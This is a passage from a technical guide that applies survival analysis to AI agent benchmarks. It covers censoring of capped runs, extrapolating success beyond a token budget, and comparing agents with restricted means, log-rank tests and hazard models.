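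*PhAIL* (2026), another robot benchmark, treats an attempt that runs out of time as right-censored and never drops an episode for having no successes. If a robot fails unrecoverably, *PhAIL* treats the time to success as infinite and counts it as the full time limit when computing an average, so the penalty doesn't depend on successful attempts. For agents, this is a sensible way to average the time to success up to a cap, but it would overstate token use, because an agent that submits a wrong answer after 10,000 tokens has used only 10,000 tokens.

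### Human times from successful attempts

Selection also affects the task-length clock. METR rates many of its tasks by the average time people took to complete them, counting only successful attempts. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that people had an incentive to drop tasks on which they were making no progress. Most attempts also had to end after eight hours. Slow attempts were therefore less likely to enter the average, so the ratings are probably too short.

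Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, after 1 and 4 hours, one gives up after 5 hours and one runs out of time after 8. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which is 2 hours here. If the analyst treats the other two attempts as censored, Kaplan–Meier estimates that half of people finish within 4 hours. The task then looks at least twice as long, and an agent that solves it gets credit for a longer task.

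METR (2026) acknowledges that survival analysis would lengthen its task time estimates, but it left out failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. That is a fair concern, but it supports censoring those attempts rather than dropping them. If someone gets bored and stops after five hours, we still know that they needed more than five hours to finish. Censoring is less convincing when people stop because they are stuck. Their chances of finishing were worse than those of the people who carried on, so even the censored estimate is too short.

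ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

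The doubling time is more robust because it depends on ratios between horizons. If every task takes 40% longer than its rating, every corrected horizon is 40% longer than the reported one and the doubling time is unchanged. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. If a task rated at length t has a true length of k × t^γ, fitting METR's logistic curve to the corrected lengths turns a horizon h into k × h^γ and divides the doubling time by γ.

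METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. If the shortest tasks were rated correctly and the longest took twice as long as their ratings, with the error growing steadily in between, γ would be 1 + log 2/log 10,000, or about 1.075. The doubling time would be 7% shorter, so even a serious error on long tasks has a modest effect on the long-run trend.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could change. METR also notes that most of its longer tasks have no human attempts, only estimates. Survival analysis can't help with tasks nobody tried, and errors in those estimates matter most for judging whether progress sped up recently.

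*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human failures differently, comparing a model's success rate with the human success rate at each task length to find the length where the two curves cross. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

Much of the crossing's faster growth may come from the geometry of the curves. If the human curve falls less steeply than the model's, a small rise in the model's curve moves the crossing a long way. If both slopes stay fixed and the human slope is 72% of the model's, the crossing grows 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, which is about the ratio of the two doubling times. Using the crossing also assumes that human failures show an inability to do the task. If many people quit because they were bored or had better-paid tasks to move on to, the human curve is too low and models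 appear to overtake people too early.

### Remedies and legitimate uses

The most reliable way to avoid selection bias is to fix the denominator before the runs start. An evaluator can safely report success on hard tasks, on tasks rated above four hours or at a budget of 2 million tokens, because the agent doesn't influence these. Conditioning on finishing, reaching a stage, taking many steps or succeeding can bias the rate, because each depends partly on the agent. Dropping tasks from a benchmark after seeing who solved them is the same mistake, and Zhao lists it among the sources of bias in horizon data.

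A conditional rate should be reported with the share of runs that met the condition. Readers can recover the success rate from "correct in 98% of finished runs, with 90% finished", but not from the 98% alone. To compare agents, the evaluator can compute the rate separately for each task or difficulty level, then average with the same weights for both agents. In the two-stage example, this works only for the easy tasks, because B never reached stage two on a hard task and so has no hard-task rate to weight.

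A conditional rate is the right quantity when someone has to make a decision after the condition is known. A user deciding whether to trust a finished answer needs to know how often finished answers are correct, and runs that never finished are irrelevant to that decision. An operator deciding whether to let a run continue past 5 million tokens needs the chance of success among runs still going at that point, preferably on the same task. A developer who wants to know where an agent fails needs success rates by stage. Someone who wants to know how soon a solution will arrive, if one does, may find the length of successful runs useful.

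Qwen3.5 9B's 97.7% is a good example. For a user who needs that model alone to answer every question, the relevant figure is 88.2%. But a user who can pass unfinished questions to another model may care more that only 2.1% of Qwen3.5 9B's responses were wrong. They would still have to measure the other model's accuracy on the unfinished questions, which are probably harder than average.

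## Estimating success beyond the budget that was run

Coding a capped run as censored avoids counting it as a failure, but adds no information about what the run would have done next. A Kaplan–Meier curve therefore ends at the largest cap. Any estimate for a bigger budget depends on a model of how successes would continue past that cap, and different models can fit the same runs equally well. People still want such estimates because a company or an attacker may spend far more on a task than the evaluator did.

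### When no run succeeds

Suppose an agent makes ten runs at a task, each capped at 5 million tokens, and all ten reach the cap without solving it. The estimated chance of success is 0%, and Greenwood's formula gives a standard error of zero. This greatly understates the uncertainty, so an upper bound on the chance of success is more useful.

If the hazard is a constant λ per million tokens, one run stays unsolved for 5 million tokens with probability e^(−5λ), and all ten do so with probability e^(−50λ). The 95% upper bound is the hazard at which ten failures would have had only a 5% chance:

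e^(−50λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/50 ≈ 0.06 per million tokens.

As a shortcut, the bound is about three divided by the total number of tokens used. At this hazard, a run of 5 million tokens has a 26% chance of success, and a run of 50 million has a 95% chance. Ten failures are therefore compatible with an agent that would nearly always succeed with ten times the budget, but also with one that never would, so the 95% is only an upper limit.

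The 26% is more trustworthy than the 95% because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the hazard. It is also the success rate q that solves (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.05. The 95% depends on the hazard staying constant after 5 million tokens. If the agent needs 6 million tokens to understand the code before it can repair it, its hazard is zero up to the cap and could be anything afterwards. Without an assumption about the hazard, the upper bound for any budget above 5 million tokens is 100%.

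An evaluator needs about 1.4 billion tokens of failed runs to lower the bound for a 50-million-token run to 10%. This could be 285 runs of 5 million tokens or 29 runs of 50 million. Both options use nearly the same number of tokens, but the long runs are the better choice because they give the bound without assuming a constant hazard.

### What happened when evaluators raised the cap

Several teams have tested agents with a higher cap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. When a conversation grew long, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the agent could continue. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other they learned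 only that the harness had saved it. Each model made five runs per task in each condition, and a run counted as solved from its first correct submission.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
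| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The table also compares very different increases in the cap, which less than doubled on SWE-Bench Pro but grew tenfold on FrontierMath. AISI, where McFadyen and colleagues work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that gain came below the upper end of their usual budgets.

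The apparent plateau on HealthBench may not be real. The cap was more than 600 times the usual budget, but hardly any run used the extra tokens. The harness stopped a run when a separate language model judged three submissions in a row to be essentially the same, and this ended 99.5% of the HealthBench runs with feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% of the unsolved runs with feedback reached the cap, compared with 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, 14% on FrontierMath and 39% on Terminal-Bench.

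So few runs are at risk near the cap that the curve would be almost flat there whatever extra tokens could achieve. An agent that keeps submitting a rejected answer is probably stuck, so counting its run as a failure is reasonable for this harness, but we still don't know whether the agent would have recovered. We could find out by letting a random share of the repeating runs continue.

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain over the last doubling of the token budget and called growth weak if it was less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the threshold is a gain of about 0.3 points over that doubling. For a model with 500 runs, it takes two successes during the doubling to exceed the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model and condition, one is enough.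 The label for any one model is therefore unreliable. The results on AISI's set of 71 cybersecurity tasks are more convincing, because all ten models tested were still improving at a cap of 50 million tokens.

About 8% of the cyber tasks mentioned earlier took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve. Some took up to 50 million, and AISI says the latest models scored even higher with over 100 million. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, compared with the rise from 2 hours to 14 hours at the frontier.

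Tokens are probably not the only limit on agents in long tasks. AISI finds that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grow as the time a human takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If tokens were the only limit, a 20-fold increase in budget should have lengthened the frontier horizon at least 20-fold, but it lengthened it about 7-fold.

The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. AISI had kept its cap at 2.5 million tokens to make results comparable over time, while acknowledging that this understated what frontier models could do. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, so the time horizon at that budget doubles about three times in the period it takes to double twice at 2.5 million. Results under the fixed cap fairly track what models can do with 2.5 million tokens, but they are a poor guide to how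 fast abilities grow at larger budgets.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a similar effect on a different set of cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. If Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed, part of the rise could come from the second attempts rather than the extra tokens. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task under either cap. If the evaluator re-runs each failure once with the larger cap, the agent solves 64% of such tasks in total, even though the larger cap didn't help. To avoid this, the evaluator can resume the capped runs from where they stopped, or run every task from scratch with the larger cap.

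### Curves that agree up to the cap

When bigger runs are too expensive, the usual approach is to fit a formula to the observed part of the curve and extend it. Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 40% within its cap of 10 million. Write F(t) for the chance of success within t million tokens. Here are four formulas that match both figures exactly:

- a straight line in the logarithm of the budget, F(t) = 0.4 + 0.1 × log₂(t/10)
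- a log-logistic curve, F(t) = 1/(1 + (m/t)^k)
- a Weibull curve, F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/b)^k)
- a constant hazard with a ceiling, F(t) = p(1 − e^(−λt)), which gives p = 0.45

| Budget (million tokens) | Straight line | Log-logistic | Weibull | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20% | 22% | 22% | 19% |
| 5 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 (the cap) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 51% | 52% | 44% |
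| 100 | 73% | 74% | 81% | 45% |

At 2.5 million tokens the curves differ by 3 points, which is hard to detect even with a few hundred runs. At twice the cap they differ by 8 points, and at ten times the cap by 36. Intervals from a single fitted model are calculated as if its formula were correct, so they leave out this disagreement. An evaluator who reports an extrapolation should show several curves.

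An evaluator can test a formula by fitting it as if the cap had been 2 million tokens, predicting success at 10 million and comparing the prediction with what happened. If the prediction is poor, the formula isn't worth extending. A good prediction is encouraging evidence that the formula can extrapolate by a factor of five in this range, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy over the next factor of five.

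Average scores over many tasks are easier to fit with a curve than scores on single tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents 134 tasks, with three independent 12-hour runs for each combination of task and model. A three-parameter curve that is S-shaped in the logarithm of time fitted the average scores well. The curves for single tasks were far less regular. Some rose steadily, while others had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs or declines. A smooth average is therefore no reason to expect steady progress on a particular task.

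### "Never" or "not yet"

The formula with a ceiling is an example of a **cure model**. Medical statisticians use cure models when some patients will never relapse, however long the study lasts. For agents, the "cured" runs are unfortunately the ones that would never solve the task. If p is the share of runs that would succeed eventually, and S₀(t) is the probability that one of those is still unsolved after t tokens, then

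S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S₀(t).

A run that succeeds at t contributes p × f₀(t) to the likelihood, where f₀ is the density of success times among the runs that would eventually succeed. A run censored at the cap C contributes (1 − p) + p × S₀(C), the chance that it would never succeed plus the chance that it would succeed only after C. Because a capped run contributes only this sum, it can't show which of the two applies.

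Suppose 100 runs have a cap of 10 million tokens. Forty succeed, all within the first 6 million, and the other sixty reach the cap, so the curve is flat for the last 4 million tokens. The data would look the same whether p were 40% and those sixty runs would never succeed, or p were 100% and all sixty would have succeeded at 11 million tokens. Any p from 40% to 100% fits equally well if the analyst leaves the shape of S₀ open. A thousand more runs with the same cap would give a more precise estimate of the plateau's height, but they wouldn't show whether the runs that reached the cap would eventually succeed.

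Cure models avoid this problem by assuming a shape for S₀. If the hazard is assumed to be constant, for example, the successes up to 6 million tokens determine how many more to expect by 10 million. If none occur, the model estimates that few of the remaining runs are solvable. This estimate depends on the assumed shape being right. If the sixty unfinished runs were on harder tasks with a low but positive hazard, the model would wrongly classify many of them as unsolvable.

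Agents sometimes succeed only late in a run. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped runs at 20 million tokens would have seen no completions, and a cure model would have had no basis for predicting any.

Continuing some of the capped runs is a much better way to estimate success at a larger budget. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed within 5 million tokens and 60 reach that cap. The evaluator picks 15 of the 60 at random and resumes them with the cap raised to 50 million. If five succeed, the estimated chance of success within 50 million tokens is 0.4 + 0.6 × 5/15, or 60%. The standard error is about 8 percentage points if the runs are independent. This uses at most 675 million extra tokens, compared with up to 2.7 billion for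 continuing all 60. The choice has to be random, because continuing only the promising runs would make the estimate too high.

### Predicting from individual tasks

On many benchmarks, the success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget grows tenfold. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (ICML 2026) that performance on individual tasks explains this better than the overall curve does. They found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task, measured on a logarithmic scale, varies little between successful runs, so each task's success rate follows its own fairly steep S-shaped curve as the budget grows.

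Steep curves can add up to a straight line. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks. The easiest takes the agent 10,000 tokens, and each further task takes twice as many as the one before. Every doubling of the budget then adds one task, or 5 percentage points. With a cap of 5.12 million tokens, the agent has solved ten tasks, and the line looks as if it would continue.

Whether the line continues depends on the ten tasks that remain. If they need 10 million tokens, 20 million and so on, it does. If the next easiest needs a billion, the curve stays flat for more than seven doublings. A straight line may therefore reflect how the benchmark's designers happened to spread task difficulty, and an evaluator who extends it is guessing about tasks the agent has not yet solved. The line also has to bend eventually, since the success rate can't exceed 100%.

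Jorgensen and colleagues approximate the curve for each task with a random-walk model. In the simplest version, a run starts some distance from the solution and moves a little closer or further away at each step. If the agent tends to make progress, nearly all runs reach the solution, and on a long task the times they take are close together relative to the average, which produces a steep S-curve. If the agent tends to drift away, a few runs reach the solution by chance and the rest never do.

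The per-task approach can save a lot of money for some purposes. The study's full evaluation ran each of 107 tasks five times with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, which could use almost 27 billion tokens. Fits to 20 runs censored at 1 million tokens distinguished successive generations of models. However, ranking two models is easier than predicting how either will do at 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that new models solve new tasks in ways that are hard to predict, and concluded that evaluators will have to keep running agents with large budgets.

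McFadyen and colleagues found much the same when they compared model generations. Newer models solved more tasks in at least two of their five runs on all six benchmarks analysed, but the tasks they could solve took fewer tokens on only four of the six. An analyst who only shifts an older model's curve towards smaller budgets would miss the tasks that the older model never solved.

### One long run or many short ones

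A budget of 50 million tokens can pay for one long run or for ten runs of 5 million. These are different bets, and an estimate for one can't stand in for the other. If S(t) is the survival function for runs at a given task, the chances of at least one success are

- 1 − S(50) for one long run
- 1 − S(5)¹⁰ for ten short ones.

If the hazard is constant, one long run has the same chance of success as a set of short runs with the same total budget has of at least one success. The 95% bound for a 50-million-token run would then also apply to ten new runs of 5 million. Otherwise the two chances can differ greatly. If an agent always needs 20 million tokens for a task, the ten short runs all fail and the long run always succeeds. If the agent instead picks the right approach 20% of the time and then finishes within 3 million tokens, but never recovers from a wrong start, the long run succeeds 20%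 of the time, while the ten short runs have an 89% chance of at least one success.

Jorgensen and colleagues found a narrow spread, so many tasks resemble the first case. If an agent needs 20 million tokens to complete a task, give or take a few million, repeated short runs waste money.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run using a benchmark's full cap with ten short runs using a tenth of it each. On Humanity's Last Exam, average success rose from 42% with one run to 61% with ten. The gain was 6 points on Terminal-Bench and 3 points on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. It was 28 points on HealthBench, though success there meant scoring above the study's median. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only near the cap on the three benchmarks where agents work with tools. Newer models gained less from splitting,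 and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten runs than with one.

This comparison is a bit unfair to long runs. The harness stopped a run that kept repeating its answer, and its remaining tokens went unused. Ten short runs with the same total token budget may use more of it, because each one starts afresh.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu and colleagues compared continued work with repeated sampling on open-ended problems, where there is always a better solution to find. They measured solution quality in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent solutions are all equally likely to be the best, so the best of a set ten times as large beats the best of the original set with odds of ten to one. Repeated sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

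Liu and colleagues followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, at first by more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing with one solution worked better than starting again. Later they gained 400 points or fewer per tenfold increase, and the budget at which this happens is a natural place to consider a restart. An analyst who extrapolated from the early gains would greatly overestimate performance in long sessions.

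### Upper bounds for a stream of tasks

Users sometimes need to estimate how many interactions to allow for before a run starts. Maor Lotan and colleagues developed a method called PROBE for tasks that arrive one after another. Before each task, it gives an upper bound on the number of interactions the agent will need. With a target of 90%, the agent should succeed within the bound on 90% of tasks, averaged over the stream.

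PROBE adjusts its bounds using past misses, which are runs that reach the bound unsolved, but some misses go unobserved. If a user stops a run after 10 interactions and the bound was 40, nobody knows whether the bound was right. PROBE therefore continues each stopped run in a sandbox with a chosen probability π, going no further than the bound. It counts each observed miss 1/π times, which is the inverse probability weighting described earlier. It raises later bounds when there are more misses than the target allows and lowers them when there are fewer.

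Ignoring the unchecked runs between updates would make the bounds erratic, so PROBE also uses a model's estimate of the chance that an unchecked bound was wrong. When it does check a run, it subtracts an amount that matches these estimates on average, so a bad model can make the bounds less efficient but doesn't bias the estimated miss rate. PROBE also chooses which runs to continue so that the expected number of extra interactions per task stays within the budget.

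The guarantee requires censoring to be independent given the task, the user's stopping point and the history so far. Each run must also have a probability of at least g of being observed as far as its bound. The method meets both conditions by design, because it randomly selects which runs to continue and keeps π at or above g.

What Maor Lotan and colleagues prove is a limit on how far average coverage can fall short of the target after any finite number of tasks. One part of that limit allows for chance in which runs the method checks. For T tasks and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, it is

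[√(2T × ln(1/δ)/g) + ln(1/δ)/3] / T.

With g = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks and 8 points after 10,000. Other terms can cancel some or all of it, but the proven guarantee may be weak for a short stream. PROBE performed better in practice than this worst case might suggest. In tests on software engineering, question answering with retrieved documents and instruction following, it came closer to its coverage target than a simpler calibrated method and gave tighter bounds.

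Coverage is an average over tasks, so a 90% target doesn't mean that each task has a 90% chance of finishing within its bound. The bounds could be too generous for easy tasks and too low for hard ones. If the agent would never succeed at 20% of the tasks in a stream, no calibration method can cover more than 80% of the tasks with finite bounds, and one that targets 90% will keep raising its bounds without reaching the target.

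## Comparing agents with survival curves and hazard models

Evaluators often compare two agents on the same tasks, or one agent under two conditions. Suppose agents A and B each make ten runs at a task with a cap of 10 million tokens. Each solves the task in six of its runs, a pass rate of 60%, but A's successes each take 1 million tokens and B's each take 8 million. Several standard methods also use the timing, and their results on these data give very different impressions.

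| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference at 5 million tokens | Success within that budget | A ahead by 60 points |
| Difference at 10 million tokens | Success within the cap | No difference |
| Restricted mean | Average tokens until success or the cap | 4.6 million for A, 8.8 million for B |
| Log-rank test | Evidence that the hazards differ | p = 0.35 |
| Cox model | Ratio of the hazards, assumed constant | 1.58 (95% interval 0.5 to 5.1) |
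| Discrete-time model | Ratio of the odds of success in each step, assumed constant | 2.1 |

### Success at a budget and average time

The simplest comparison is the difference in success rates at a budget t. With a Kaplan–Meier curve for each agent, this is

D(t) = S_B(t) − S_A(t).

If the two sets of runs are independent, the variance of D(t) is the sum of the two Greenwood variances. At 10 million tokens the difference is zero, with a standard error of 22 percentage points. Greenwood's formula doesn't give a useful variance at 5 million tokens, because B has no successes yet. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.01 there, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The evaluator should choose the budget before seeing the results, because the agents look equal at 10 million tokens but very different at 5 million.

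The restricted mean survival time, the area under the curve mentioned earlier, can be computed up to any limit L:

RMST(L) = E[min(T, L)] = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt.

The restricted mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 million tokens for A and 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8 million for B. The difference of 4.2 million is the area between the two curves, which are 60 percentage points apart for 7 million tokens. Royston and Parmar (2013) point out in *Restricted mean survival time* that when no observation is censored before L, the restricted mean is the ordinary mean of min(T, L). An ordinary t-test therefore works here. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 million tokens, and p is about 0.02.

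Whether A and B differ in capability or only in efficiency depends on the token budget. With 10 million tokens, the agents are equally capable and A is more efficient. With 5 million, A can often do the task and B can't, so the same difference in speed becomes a difference in capability. Someone judging whether a model could help a well-funded attacker should look mainly at the largest budget, where the agents tie.

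A company that pays for the tokens needs to know the cost per success. If it restarts failed runs and uses the best cap for each agent, A needs about 1.7 million tokens per success and B about 13.3 million. B would be cheaper if its tokens cost a tenth as much as A's, so the company should measure time to success in dollars rather than tokens.

Two agents can also have the same restricted mean but perform differently. Suppose agent G solves the task in five of ten runs, always at 2 million tokens, and agent H solves it in eight of ten, always at 5 million. With a limit of 10 million tokens, both have a restricted mean of 6 million, but G is far better at a budget of 4 million and H is better at 10 million. An evaluator should therefore report the restricted mean alongside the success rate at the limit. It also helps to plot the difference in restricted means against the limit. *Analyzing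 differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values* (Ambrogi, Iacobelli and Andersen, 2022) studies this kind of curve for cases where survival curves cross.

Runs that end in wrong answers should be assigned the restricted mean's time limit, L, like the unrecoverable failures in *PhAIL*. Otherwise, an agent that quickly submits wrong answers will look fast. With this scoring, the restricted mean is the area under one minus the cumulative incidence of success, up to L.

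### The log-rank test

The log-rank test is the usual test of whether two survival curves differ. At each success time, the analyst works out how many successes A would have had if both agents had the same hazard. If n_A of the n runs at risk belong to A, n_B belong to B, and d runs succeed, the expected number for A is d × n_A/n. Let O and E be A's total observed and expected successes. The statistic is

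χ² = (O − E)²/V, with V = Σ n_A n_B d(n − d) / (n²(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all success times. The analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

| Tokens (millions) | At risk, A | At risk, B | Successes | A's successes | Expected for A | Added to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3.00 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1.71 | 0.75 |

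This gives χ² = (6 − 4.71)²/1.86 = 0.89 and p = 0.35. A has three more successes than expected at 1 million tokens but 1.7 fewer at 8 million, and these differences partly cancel. With ten times as many runs in the same proportions, p would be about 0.002, so the test can detect the difference but has little power to do so.

The test also uses only the order of the successes. If B always succeeded at 1.1 million tokens instead of 8 million, the test result would be the same, even though hardly anyone would care about the remaining difference in speed. By contrast, the difference in restricted means would shrink from 4.2 million tokens to 60,000.

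The test works better when one group does better throughout. In the lung cancer trial described earlier, Clark and colleagues report 54 relapses in the group that received chemotherapy, compared with 70.6 expected if chemotherapy made no difference. The statistic is 9.1, which is strong evidence of a difference. They also note that the test gives a p-value but no estimate of the size of the effect.

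### Models of the hazard

The Cox model does estimate an effect, and it can adjust for several factors at once. Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part II*, write it as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + … + b_p x_p).

Here h₀ is a baseline hazard of any shape, the x's are factors such as the agent or the prompt, and exp(b₁) is the **hazard ratio** for a one-unit increase in x₁. With success as the event, a ratio above one is good news. To estimate the coefficients, the analyst takes each success in turn and writes down the chance that it would happen to that run rather than to another run at risk:

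exp(b·x_i) / Σ exp(b·x_j), summed over all runs j at risk.

The baseline hazard cancels, so the analyst doesn't have to specify it. The fitted coefficients maximise the product of these chances. For A and B, the hazard ratio is 1.58, using a common approximation for ties. This ratio doesn't describe either agent at any point, because all the successes at 1 million tokens are A's and all those at 8 million are B's.

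The model assumes **proportional hazards**, which means that one agent's hazard is the same multiple r of the other's at every moment. It follows that

S_A(t) = S_B(t)^r.

B leaves 40% of runs unsolved at the cap, so a constant hazard ratio of 1.58 would imply that A leaves 0.4^1.58, or 23%, unsolved. In fact, A also leaves 40% unsolved.

A hazard ratio for success can also mislead when agents can submit wrong answers, because the agent with the higher hazard of success may solve fewer tasks. Suppose one agent has hazards of 0.10 for success and 0.30 for a wrong answer, and another has 0.05 for each. The first has twice the hazard of success but eventually solves 25% of tasks, compared with 50% for the second. A comparison of success rates should use the cumulative incidence of success instead.

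An **accelerated failure time** model rescales time instead of multiplying the hazard: S_A(t) = S_B(φt). If φ = 2, A needs half as many tokens as B to reach any given success rate, which is often easier to understand than a hazard ratio. In the example, φ = 8 matches the success times, but it also implies that B would still be at 60% after 80 million tokens, and nobody ran B that far.

#### Logistic regression on steps

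When time comes in steps, an analyst can fit a hazard model with ordinary logistic regression. The data have one row for each step of each run, up to the event or the end of observation. The outcome is 1 in the row where the event happens and 0 in all others. The model is

log[h_i(t)/(1 − h_i(t))] = α_t + β·x_i,

where α_t sets the baseline for step t and exp(β) is an odds ratio. This works because the likelihood of a run that succeeds at step 8 is (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(7)) × h(8), the same as the likelihood of seven failures and one success in a logistic regression. When the hazard in each step is small, the odds ratio is close to a hazard ratio.

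With steps of 1 million tokens, A contributes 46 rows and B contributes 88, but only 12 of these rows contain a success. Steps without successes provide no information about the agents, so analysts usually merge them or fit a smooth curve for α_t. This format's advantage is that factors can change during a run. For example, an analyst could include whether the agent has already run its tests, or let the difference between the agents vary from step to step.

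### Why hazards are often not proportional

Under proportional hazards, one agent has the higher hazard throughout, so the two survival curves can't cross. This assumption often fails for agents. One may solve the easy tasks quickly and then stall, while another starts slowly and keeps improving. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra budget also suggests that the hazard ratio between a newer and an older model changes with the budget.

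A constant hazard ratio on every task doesn't guarantee a constant ratio overall. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, use hypothetical drug trials to explain this problem. Suppose half of an agent evaluation's tasks are easy and half are hard. In every million tokens, agent J has an 80% chance of solving an unsolved easy task and a 10% chance of solving an unsolved hard one. Agent K's chances are half of these.

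| Million tokens | Pooled hazard, J | Pooled hazard, K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.0% | 22.5% | 2.0 |
| Second | 22.7% | 18.5% | 1.2 |
| Third | 13.3% | 15.0% | 0.9 |

As with agents C and D earlier, the better agent runs out of easy tasks sooner. A Cox model fitted to the pooled runs would average these ratios, and the result would depend on where the evaluator set the cap. Differences in success rates avoid this problem because the overall difference is the average of the differences on easy and hard tasks.

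Statisticians disagree about how serious this problem is in medicine, and Dumas and Stensrud cite several defences of the hazard ratio. The problem is probably worse for agents, because a benchmark can mix tasks an agent nearly always solves with tasks it almost never solves.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) found non-proportional hazards in a study of nine chatbot models over 36,951 conversation turns. Each conversation began with a correct answer, followed by up to eight messages challenging it, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim of expertise. The event was the model's first wrong answer. A test of the Cox model rejected proportional hazards for the effect of an abrupt change between consecutive messages (p = 0.02 to 0.03), and more strongly for terms that let such effects differ between models (p = 0.003).

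Li and colleagues also found that accelerated failure time models predicted much better than Cox models, with an average squared error of about 0.18 compared with 0.34. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the better models used summaries of a whole conversation, including the total change in the user's messages. That total grows with every turn, so it may partly indicate how long the conversation lasted. To predict the rest of a run, an analyst should use only what was known at the time.

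Non-proportional hazards also affect how many runs an evaluator needs. Royston and Parmar compared hypothetical trials based on ovarian cancer data. With proportional hazards, the log-rank test needed 462 patients and a test of restricted means needed 463. When the benefit was large at first and then faded, the tests needed 389 and 328 patients, respectively.

The restricted mean is likely to do worse for agents whose curves separate late. If two agents are tied until 9 million tokens and one then leads by 20 points, their restricted means at 10 million differ by only 0.2 million tokens. The difference between the curves at the cap measures such a late gain better.

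### Allowing for shared tasks

The standard errors for A and B assume independent runs, which is reasonable for a single task but not for a benchmark with several runs per task, as explained earlier.

**Cluster-robust standard errors** leave the estimate unchanged and correct its uncertainty. For a single coefficient b, the variance is approximately

Var(b̂) ≈ Σ u_k² / I²,

where I measures how sharply the log-likelihood peaks at the estimate and u_k adds up how strongly each run at task k pulls the estimate up or down. When the runs at a task all pull the same way, u_k is large and the standard error grows. The method needs a fairly large number of tasks to be reliable. Resampling whole tasks, as described earlier, does the same job for any of the measures in this section, provided that both agents' runs at a task stay together.

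The evaluator has to choose the right clusters. Li and colleagues clustered by conversation, which accounts for correlation between turns in the same conversation. But all nine models answered questions from the same set of 700, and conversations about the same question are probably correlated too.

A **shared frailty** model represents task difficulty directly. Each task has an unobserved multiplier θ_k on the hazard, with an average of one, and every run at the task shares it. Antony Oliver, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty*, propose this for the time agents take to complete a task:

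P(T > t | task k) = S(t)^θ_k.

If S(t) is 50%, a task with θ = 2 is still unsolved at time t in 25% of runs, and one with θ = 0.1 in 93% of runs. Runs on the same task are independent given θ, but not when θ is unknown, because one agent's quick success then suggests that the task is easy for the others too.

The two approaches also estimate different things. Clustering estimates the pooled hazard ratio, which falls from 2 to 0.9 in the example of J and K, with a more accurate standard error. A well-fitting frailty model estimates the ratio on a given task, which is 2 throughout. However, it assumes that this ratio is the same on every task, which is wrong if one agent is good at cryptography and another at web security.

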